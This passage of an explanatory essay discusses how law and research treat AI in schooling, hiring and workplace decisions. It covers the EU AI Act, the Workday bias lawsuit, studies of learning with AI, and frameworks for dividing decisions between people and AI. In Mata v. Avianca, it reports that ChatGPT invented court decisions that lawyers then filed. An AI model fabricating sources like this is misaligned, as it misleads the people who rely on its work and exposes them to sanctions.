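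Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Schools and employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system.

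Software is exempt if it does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment without materially influencing it. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so a developer can't claim it by calling a ranking of applicants "preparatory". A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could qualify, even though an applicant can miss out on an interview if the tool omits a foreign diploma.

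The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. When they apply, the Act will also fill some of the gap that Article 22 leaves. People seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask the school or employer what part the high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made it. Daniel could use this right without proving that the recruiter had rubber-stamped the system's output.

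The Act requires suitable overseers but doesn't require a school to show that they catch errors, a weakness Green found in many oversight policies. The Act gives a regulator a basis for asking how many errors a school's overseers find, but the regulator would have to think to ask.

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to a school that scans Leah's typed messages for signs of distress. From January 2027 a California law, AB 1883, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state. Its wording doesn't seem to be limited to faces and voices, so it may be broader than the European ban, but it doesn't protect pupils.

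Banning an AI system avoids the question of whether anyone checks its output properly. A ban works for emotion recognition because schools and employers lose little by giving it up. It would be much harder to justify for marking or screening software, which can help people when an institution uses it well.

### Deciding by law who must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further than any of these. It covers people who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

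The directive also protects the people who check the software. They must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. None of the American laws in the table is known to offer checkers similar protection.

On its face, the directive rules out the automatic temporary block that seemed reasonable for a dangerous driver, since even a suspension requires a human decision. Platforms will need staff on duty at night or will have to leave a suspect account open until someone arrives. That may be justified, given the harm a closed account does to a driver. But the directive raises the same problem as Article 22, since someone who approves 500 alerts a day has formally "taken" 500 decisions. It also applies only to platforms, so if software manages Amina's warehouse shift much as an app manages a driver, she has to rely on the GDPR and the AI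 Act.

### Can the company that built the tool be liable?

Rules about process do little for someone who has already lost a job. In most countries, an applicant who suffers discrimination can sue the employer, and the employer can't defend itself by blaming the software. Whether the applicant can also sue the software vendor is less settled, and the main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a company that sells personnel systems to employers, rather than the employers he had applied to. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched those of the work he was already doing for that employer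 as a contractor.

American discrimination law applies to employers and to their agents. Workday argued that it merely supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). She reasoned that if an employer hands a traditional part of its job, such as rejecting applicants, to another company, that company is its agent and can itself be liable, whether it uses people or software to do the work.

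The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This is the legal form of the responsibility gap, and the judge said that the agency rule exists to close it. She could close it because it came from a reading of the statute, not from any difficulty in foreseeing what a learning machine would do.

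Not every software company is an agent. The judge said that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A general chatbot falls somewhere in between. If a recruiter pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the best five, the chatbot does what Workday's tools allegedly did, but its maker may never have agreed to screen anybody. The judge emphasized the function that an employer delegates, which could support either answer on whether the chatbot's maker is an agent.

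The judge dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for employers. She let the "disparate impact" claim continue, which alleges that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. She was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to go forward.

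### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants over forty sue together. She reasoned that they could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantaged them, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 she held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

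In September the applicants asked the court to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability discrimination (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday asked the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show the tools had been used on them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). At that point no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do, and says in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

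Workday's point about differences between employers is serious, because the same score does different amounts of harm if one company uses the tool to rank applicants and another ignores the ranking. But the defence would leave applicants in a difficult position if employers could also reply that they trusted the vendor. The applicants' case is strongest on whether the tool itself scores one group lower, which doesn't depend on what each employer did with the score.

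They claim that Black applicants' rejections were more than 18 standard deviations from what one would expect, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain a result that far from expected, but the gap could still be small. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 80% and 81% would be about 18 standard deviations apart. A court would need to know the size of the gap and whether differences in qualifications explain it.

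Outsiders may also struggle to see how well a vendor has tested its tool. In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because it was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. Companies may test more honestly if the results can't be used against them, but applicants then have to reconstruct from outside what the vendor may already know. Employers have more power than applicants to get a vendor's results. They also have good reason to insist on seeing them before buying a tool, because under California's civil rights rules the quality and recency of an employer's own testing count as evidence when somebody accuses it of discrimination.

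### What liability doesn't reach

Nobody is held liable unless somebody sues or a regulator acts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory to enforce civil rights law, which leaves cases like Mobley's to private lawyers. Even when somebody sues, according to *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), two recent decisions show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim before anybody establishes whether it used AI.

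In Europe, breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money doesn't go to the applicant. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have helped people sue over harm from AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not a lost job or a lower degree. An applicant in Europe can still sue an employer for discrimination, or claim compensation for a GDPR breach if she can show that it harmed her.

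Discrimination law may not help Daniel. The hiring tool in his case marked people down for having held short jobs, which isn't a protected characteristic. He might have a disparate impact claim if he belonged to an ethnic minority that was overrepresented among workers on fixed-term contracts. Otherwise, employers are mostly free to make foolish hiring decisions like this one.

This is true even if every employer he applies to uses the same tool and rejects him for the same reason. Of the laws described here, Colorado's right to a human review probably comes closest to helping him, because he can use it without showing that anyone discriminated.

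## What should learners and workers keep doing themselves?

Institutions have to explain their decisions to the people they judge. People who use AI for their own work usually don't owe anyone that kind of explanation, but they may still have good reasons to do some of the work themselves.

Suppose Leah is now seventeen and has to write a history essay that counts for a fifth of her A level. Writing it should teach her to weigh one source against another. She is also responsible for what it says, and her teacher may ask why she trusted a particular diary. And she gets credit for it, because universities use the grade to judge what she can do.

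These three reasons don't always apply together. An accountant with twenty years' experience learns nothing from adding up figures, so she can leave that to a spreadsheet, but she is still responsible for the total. Someone who studies Italian for pleasure is accountable to nobody and earns no credit, but he won't learn the language by having an app translate for him.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

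*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic, pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

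During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Neither group did better than the textbook pupils in the exam, where the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils simply asked GPT Base for the answer, which it got right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions as well as instructions to give hints, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from wrong answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a pupil who copies a correct answer still hasn't practised. The GPT Base pupils also thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so learners can't rely on their own sense of progress.

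Adults can have the same problem when they learn at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the research. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing errors unaided taught people how the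 library worked.

They also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
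| Asked questions at first, then let it write the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. Most of the careful users also did only about as well as the programmers who had no AI. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them all the same fee, so the participants had less reason to understand the library than someone who expects to use it for years.

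### When AI helped people learn

Two other experiments found that AI improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let half of the groups use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI.

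Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Only 9%, probably about seven people, had it do the work for them. Those students handed in better essays that day than the group without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later.

The time limit probably matters a lot. Both groups spent about the same time learning on average, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay an hour early may not spend that hour reading about gene editing.

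*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that practising with an AI that did most of the work still improved people's writing. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on clear writing, and some then practised on a cover letter, with or without a tool that instantly rewrote it. Those who had used the tool then wrote better letters without it than those who had practised unaided, by 0.38 standard deviations. They were still ahead a day later, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. In a later experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

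A language model scored the letters on the same principles that the tool applied, which may have raised the scores of people who had seen the tool's work. But human readers also slightly preferred their letters, choosing them 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. Perhaps examples work well for cover letters because a reader can see what makes a letter good, whereas the correct answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve it.

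The evidence is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The average effect of AI was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the studies let students use AI in the final test, so they partly measured what students could do with help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian et al., 2026) found in trials with 1,222 people that participants with AI did better at first, but once they lost it, they gave up sooner and did worse.

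Very few of these studies last longer than a few weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams in elite contests. AI may not be the cause, since people who were losing interest may have turned to it for that reason. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of AI use at work cover millions of tasks and show what people produce, but not what they learn.

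People seem to learn when they ask AI for explanations, attempt the problem themselves, or study a good example and then write their own. They seem to learn little when it produces the answer and they move on. Leah, for example, could argue with a chatbot about her sources, close it, and then write the essay. Intending to work this way may not be enough, though. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse without it.

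### What a signature promises

A professional who signs a document tells other people that they can rely on it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and ChatGPT invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

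Some judges have since gone further. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and reported them to the state bar. One had added citations invented by ChatGPT to court filings, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking them.

These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem that people need to understand their work. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a decision exists, and so could software. It is much harder to tell whether a real decision supports the lawyer's argument, or whether the other side has a better one. If a judge asks about that in court, the lawyer has to answer at once with her own reasons, which she can do only if she understands the argument about as well as if she had made it herself.

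Professionals sometimes sign for work they don't fully understand. An architect relies on a structural engineer's calculations, but the engineer signs them and can explain them. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot has no such colleague, so she needs enough knowledge to notice its mistakes.

Experienced lawyers may already have that knowledge. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not that of junior lawyers. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) argues that AI disrupts three ways lawyers become experts: drafting arguments, following connections during research, and learning how sure to be. She also sees a gap in the profession's rules, which are written as if there will always be new experts. A rule that the signing lawyer must check everything doesn't require anyone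 to train the lawyers who will sign in twenty years.

Programming has a similar problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students using coding agents could finish tasks without understanding the code. Shen and Tamkin point out that people need to be able to find errors to supervise AI, and their AI group did worst at that skill.

A junior employee can't easily decide on her own to work without AI. If she spends six hours on a draft that her colleagues produce in one with AI, she may look slow, and nobody will see what she has learned until much later. Although her employer benefits from her speed now, it will eventually need her judgment, so it should choose some work for her to do unaided and not compare her time on it with anyone else's.

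### Credit for work that AI did

People also want to do things themselves so that the result is their own achievement. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a key part of meaningful work and that AI creates "achievement gaps" at work, which they present as the reverse of responsibility gaps. If software plans Amina's shifts and the warehouse has its best month ever, she may have done too little to deserve the praise.

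Tigard, who also denies that AI creates responsibility gaps, replies in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* that automation does threaten the value of work, but that the claim about achievement gaps is much less worrying because it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. The comparison with responsibility gaps does seem strained. Someone who is harmed has a complaint if nobody answers for the harm, but if a warehouse has a good month and nobody deserves praise for it, nobody has lost anything they were owed.

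But Amina may have lost something she valued, even if nobody owed it to her. Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* distinguishes a weak claim, that automation may create some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that people may on balance lose opportunities for achievement. The weak claim is almost certainly true, but the strong one depends on what people do next. Amina may achieve more than before if she uses the time she saves to train drivers, but she probably won't if her company uses it to give her a second warehouse and more software. Employers therefore have a good deal of control over whether the strong claim comes true.

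### Undisclosed AI in coursework

Credit matters in a different way at school, because other people rely on grades to judge what a student can do. In March 2026 Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, asked the exam boards to do more about AI in coursework. According to Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026), a student who has AI do the work misses the learning that the coursework is for, and if she doesn't disclose using AI, her marks no longer fully reflect her own work.

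Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) says that generating coursework with AI without proper disclosure is cheating, and warns that students can lose the entire qualification. In 2025, students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases, but these cover every kind of malpractice, including taking phones into exams. Exam boards have detected relatively few cases of AI misuse.

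Disclosing AI use deals only with the objection about credit. If Leah says that AI wrote two of her paragraphs, her teacher can give her no marks for them and the grade won't mislead anyone, but she still hasn't learned to write them herself.

Bauckham's *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating* argues that cheating with AI would make grades reflect access to technology and not what students can do. A critic could reply that most jobs now allow AI, so employers would rather know how well Leah works with it. An exam board could offer a qualification that tests this, as long as everyone knew what it tested. But Leah's present qualification is supposed to show what she can do herself, so undisclosed AI work would mislead employers even if they would rather know how well she uses AI.

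A teacher who uses a chatbot to help mark coursework isn't earning a grade and usually isn't learning to mark, so the main reasons for pupils to do the coursework themselves don't usually apply to her. She does have to answer for the mark, though. If she couldn't explain it, pupils could fairly call her hypocritical, because she too would be passing off a judgment she didn't make.

The rule is hard to enforce. *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* (Booth, 2026) reports that pupils have admitted to Bauckham that they use AI without telling their teachers. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) tells suspicious teachers to ask students to explain their thinking and describe how they worked. It also encourages them to question anything that doesn't sound like the student, which could lead them to suspect someone who has simply improved.

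FE Week's *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* reports that Bauckham now worries about the long-term viability of assessment outside exams. Exams would protect the credit, but students would learn less, because an exam leaves no time for work such as spending three weeks comparing diaries. A better compromise might be to keep the essay and give some of the marks for a conversation with a teacher about it.

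### Does moral judgment fade without practice?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral character depends on skills, such as noticing what another person needs and judging how to respond. People develop these skills by practising them in varied situations. If machines handle those situations instead, people may lose the skills or never acquire them, much as some craft skills disappeared when factories adopted machines. Vallor didn't think this was inevitable, because technology might also strengthen moral skills.

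Suppose Amina has to tell one of her drivers that he didn't get a promotion, and an AI writes the message. It may be kinder than the one she would have written. But after two years of sending AI-written messages, she may find it harder to work out what to say to a disappointed driver in person.

No experiment seems to have tested whether moral judgment declines in this way, and the nearest evidence concerns other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but it suggests that even experts can lose a skill fairly quickly. Liu and colleagues' finding that people give up sooner is also relevant,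 because dealing with people well takes patience.

Moral skill may hold up better than skill at spotting growths, because Amina will still get practice when she argues with her sister or a colleague needs her help. She might even learn from seeing a considerate message, as people did from the cover letters. To test this, researchers could randomly give some new managers an AI that drafts their difficult messages. After six months, experienced staff could watch and rate all the managers as they handle a difficult conversation unaided. The staff would disagree about some ratings but would probably agree about which managers had listened.

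### Letting an AI choose a course or career

Daniel is tired of rejections and asks a chatbot whether to train as an electrician or keep applying for supervisor jobs. He tells it about his savings, his exam results and the jobs he has enjoyed. It tells him to train as an electrician. Could he reasonably just do what it says?

Chatbots' career advice can be biased, but suppose the advice Daniel gets is as good as a careful human adviser's. He wrongs nobody by following it, unless his family depends on his income and he hasn't asked them. Otherwise, if letting the AI decide is wrong, it must be because Daniel himself loses something.

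The philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. On this view, a career is worth more to Daniel if he chose it for reasons he accepts. Comparing the two jobs himself might also teach him that he would miss looking after a team, which would help him with later decisions too. When the training gets difficult in its second year, knowing that the chatbot told him to do it won't help him decide whether to carry on.

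One reply is that people have always deferred to someone. They join the family trade, take a teacher's advice or pick the highest-ranked university, and most of us don't think this makes their lives any less their own. Some of them had much less freedom than Daniel, because a parent can be hurt or withhold money and a chatbot can't. For a student whose family has already decided that she will be a doctor, a chatbot may be the first to suggest anything else.

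Some evidence even suggests that letting something else decide can turn out well. The economist Steven Levitt recruited people who couldn't make up their minds about decisions such as whether to quit a job, and had them toss a coin on his website. In *Heads or Tails*, he reports that people whose toss came up for making a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before. But these people were already torn between the two options, and they could ignore the coin.

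The reply seems right about a single decision, but a chatbot differs from parents and rankings in ways that matter over time. A ranking is the same for everyone, so Daniel knows he must consider his circumstances himself. The chatbot's answer seems to take them into account already, which leaves him with less to think about. He also can't ask his mother about every choice he makes, but he could easily start asking a chatbot. If he does, he may get out of practice at working out what he wants.

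How much he loses by relying on the AI also depends on what he has not yet decided. If he knows that he wants a secure income without moving house, he is mostly asking the AI which job provides that, and he can reasonably accept its answer. If he doesn't know whether he cares more about money or about leading a team, the AI would have to settle that for him. It can help by describing what each choice would be like, but he would do better to write down which way he is leaning before he asks for its recommendation. If the recommendation then disappoints him, he has learned something about what he wants.

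## How can a decision be divided between people and AI?

Daniel can decide how much of his career choice to leave to a chatbot. A university or an employer decides this for the people it judges, so it needs a method it can defend to them. Some published methods start from what people say they would hand over to AI, and others start from the task.

### What people say they would hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed American adults on a website for paid online work. The survey covered 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to walking the dog. Each participant rated the difficulty and risk of one task and how much they trusted an AI to do it. They then chose one of four arrangements: the person working alone (1), the person leading (2), the AI leading (3), or the AI working alone (4).

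No task's average rating reached 3.5, the researchers' threshold for a preference for full automation. Hiring averaged 2.2 when participants imagined asking somebody else to do it and 1.8 when they imagined doing it themselves. Trust in the AI's ability predicted their choices best, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 in the two versions of the survey. How much they wanted the AI to explain itself made no detectable difference to their choices.

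These averages are uncertain because only about five people rated each task in each version, and they agreed little more than they would by chance. The tasks did not include marking or dismissals. The answers also predate current chatbots, and if people's choices depend on how much they trust the machine's ability, those choices should change as machines improve. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 48% of 2,156 written answers described an AI doing work on its own, and the share was 77% for scheduling appointments. Many of these people still wanted to make the final decision. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how much opinion has changed.

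Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced a scale that has since become common. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to succeed.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

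Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, after a short recorded interview about their work. A group of 52 AI experts also judged what level of human involvement each task required with the technology of the time, with at least two experts judging each task.

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3. Overall, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter. AI has improved a good deal since early 2025, so the experts would probably now choose lower levels for many tasks.

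The survey asked workers how much collaboration a task would need "to complete this task effectively", so it measured their views of what good work requires and left out the people the work affects. A manager who trusts the software might put dismissals at H1 without anyone having asked the staff. A single level also doesn't show who does which part of the work. At H3, a manager and an AI could share an appraisal equally with the AI choosing the criteria and the manager typing up the result, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues add that studies of preferences mostly examine what workers want AI to do, rather than the authority workers have once an employer has installed it. A loan officer may want H4 but have to announce refusals he can't change.

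The scale may be more useful for running tests. *HAS-Bench* (2026) turns each level into settings that determine when an AI agent consults a person and what that person may decide. Researchers can run the same task at several levels and compare the results. A university could run a similar test on last year's essays before choosing an arrangement for this year's.

### Methods that start from the task

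*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers a framework from Google DeepMind for deciding what to hand to an AI agent. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including how serious failure would be, whether the effects can be undone, how easily someone can check the result, and how far success is a matter of preference. It also proposes "contract-first decomposition", which means handing over a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise breaking it into smaller tasks until each can be verified.

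Some of the marking of a dissertation can be divided between software and a person. Software can check whether each cited book exists, whether a quotation matches its source and whether the text is within the word limit, and a marker can quickly confirm any of these. But dividing up the question of whether an argument is original only produces more questions that also call for judgement. For subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a person specify what they value and respond to successive attempts. That suits a client choosing a logo, who can go by what she likes, but a marker has to hold every student to the same standard.

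The framework also covers agents that pass work on to other agents. At a "liability firebreak", an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An employer whose recruitment agent hired a second agent to run background checks would need a rule like this. Since the law doesn't treat AI systems as persons, a company would have to bear any liability that the agent "accepted". The framework is conceptual, and its disputes procedure is only for whoever hands out the work and whoever does it. That excludes the job applicant, who may have the most to lose.

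Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, focus on the human's role. They object that a rule such as "complex cases go to a human" doesn't specify what the human should do. Their method is to look for the facts that a rule has left out, as Daniel's rejection illustrates.

1. State the rule. Applicants with several short jobs tend to leave early.
2. State when it holds. It holds for people who chose to leave those jobs.
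3. Find a real case in which it failed. Daniel completed every one of his contracts.
4. Identify the fact that separates the two. Here it is why each job ended.
5. Establish that fact in each new case, and send the case to a person only when the system can't establish it reliably.

Often this doesn't require a person, since the application form could ask why each job ended. If Daniel's answer was unclear, a recruiter would call him with a specific question, which is a much better task than being told to "review the score".

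Li and Zhao present their claims as untested hypotheses. The method also depends on noticing failures, but Daniel's employer never learned of its mistake. Staff may keep quiet about failures if the records could count against them, and Li and Zhao warn that a company could mistake their silence for a sign that its rules are complete. The method also gives people a role only where a fact is missing. If a system knew every relevant fact about an employee, the method would give nobody a reason to speak to her before it dismissed her.

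### Eight parts and four tests

All these methods work better on parts of a decision than on the whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Decisions about people also need someone to choose the standards beforehand and deal with the consequences afterwards. These decisions can be divided into eight parts: setting the aim and criteria, gathering evidence, applying the criteria, handling exceptions, deciding, explaining, hearing appeals and repairing harm. Applying the criteria produces a provisional result, such as a proposed mark. Deciding is the step where the institution adopts a result and the result takes effect.

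Four questions help to allocate each part:

- How badly could a mistake here hurt the person?
- Could the institution undo it before it did lasting damage?
- Would anybody notice it?
- Would the reason for using a person disappear if software did this part as accurately?

Turning the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because good ratings on other points can outweigh a serious risk. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) gives smaller companies a formula for choosing which processes to give to AI agents. A company rates a process from 1 to 5 on nine points, such as how often it occurs and how easily someone can verify the result, and adds up the ratings, with the risk rating reversed. A process with the worst possible risk and perfect ratings on everything else would score 41 out of 45, which makes it a strong candidate. The paper prevents this result for dismissals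 by listing them separately among the uses to avoid.

It is better to start with the last question. If there is a good reason other than accuracy for a person to do part of a decision, a person should do that part and software should only help. If accuracy is the only reason, software can take over once it does at least as well as people, as long as somebody would notice its mistakes and could undo them. If mistakes would stay hidden, the institution needs another way to find them, such as having people redo a random sample of the work from scratch. If those mistakes would also be serious and permanent, the institution should have the results of that check before it hands anything over.

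Each part of the decision given to people then needs a named person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that naming a manager who can't understand or change the system fails the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The institution should also specify what it expects of that person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes someone who is a necessary link in the decision from an overseer, who monitors the process and can step in. An overseer needn't look at every case, so a university that has only an overseer shouldn't tell students that a person decided their marks.

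### A final-year dissertation

Suppose Leah is now at university and hands in a history dissertation that counts for a quarter of her degree. Her department has 100 dissertations to mark and might divide the work between people and AI like this.

| Part | Harm from a mistake | Can the university undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Is accuracy the reason for a person? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
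| Setting criteria | High, for every student | Not once students have started | Rarely | No | Dr Osei, who runs the module |
| Gathering evidence | Moderate | Yes | Usually | Yes | Software checks references, and Dr Lind, the first marker, follows up |
| Applying criteria | High | Until Leah graduates | Rarely | Partly | Dr Lind and Dr Marsh, separately |
| Handling exceptions | High | Until Leah graduates | If Leah speaks up | Partly | Dr Osei |
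| Deciding | High | With difficulty | Rarely | No | Professor Grant, who chairs the examination board |
| Explaining | Moderate | Yes | Yes, Leah can read it | No | Dr Lind |
| Hearing appeals | High | Rarely | Rarely | No | Dr Novak, from another department |
| Repairing harm | High | Partly | If Leah complains | Partly | Professor Grant |

Checking references suits software because Dr Lind can confirm a suspected fake by looking for the book. She should also look up a few references that the software passed, since nobody would otherwise find the fakes it missed.

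Dr Lind and Dr Marsh each read the dissertation and record a mark, because the models in the Cambridge test pulled marks toward the middle. Even if later models don't, Leah could still want a person to read a year's work. The software also marks the dissertation, but nobody sees its marks until the results are final. Koch and Wellbrock call this kind of trial "shadow mode".

Li and Zhao's method helps with exceptions. Suppose the department gives extra time to students who have been ill, and an archive that Leah depended on closes for two months. Both cases depend on how much working time the student lost through no fault of her own. Software can often work that out from a doctor's letter or the archive's notice. If the documents aren't enough, Dr Osei talks to the student.

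If Leah appeals, Dr Novak, who took no part in the first mark, can order a new one. If the first mark turns out to be wrong, Professor Grant corrects it and writes to any master's course that turned Leah down because of it. Software can search for other students affected by the same mistake, but Professor Grant should apologise to Leah himself.

The strongest objection is that this arrangement takes a lot of staff time and changes very little. Every dissertation still gets two full readings. If each takes two hours, the second readings alone use 200 hours, which academics could spend helping students while they can still improve their work. That is a real loss, and second markers may often add nothing.

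The department can use the hidden marks to check whether the second reading is worth the time. Suppose the software chooses the same class as the first marker for 50 of the 100 dissertations, and the second marker disagrees with the first on 30. If 15 of those 30 disagreements fall among the 50, the software's agreement doesn't make a dispute any less likely, and dropping the second reading for those 50 would hide half of the disputes. If only two fall among the 50, disputes are much less likely when the software agrees with the first marker. Second markers could then read a random ten of the 50 and save 80 hours. Until the department has figures like these for its own dissertations, preferably for more than one year, it should keep the second reader.

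### A dismissal for poor performance

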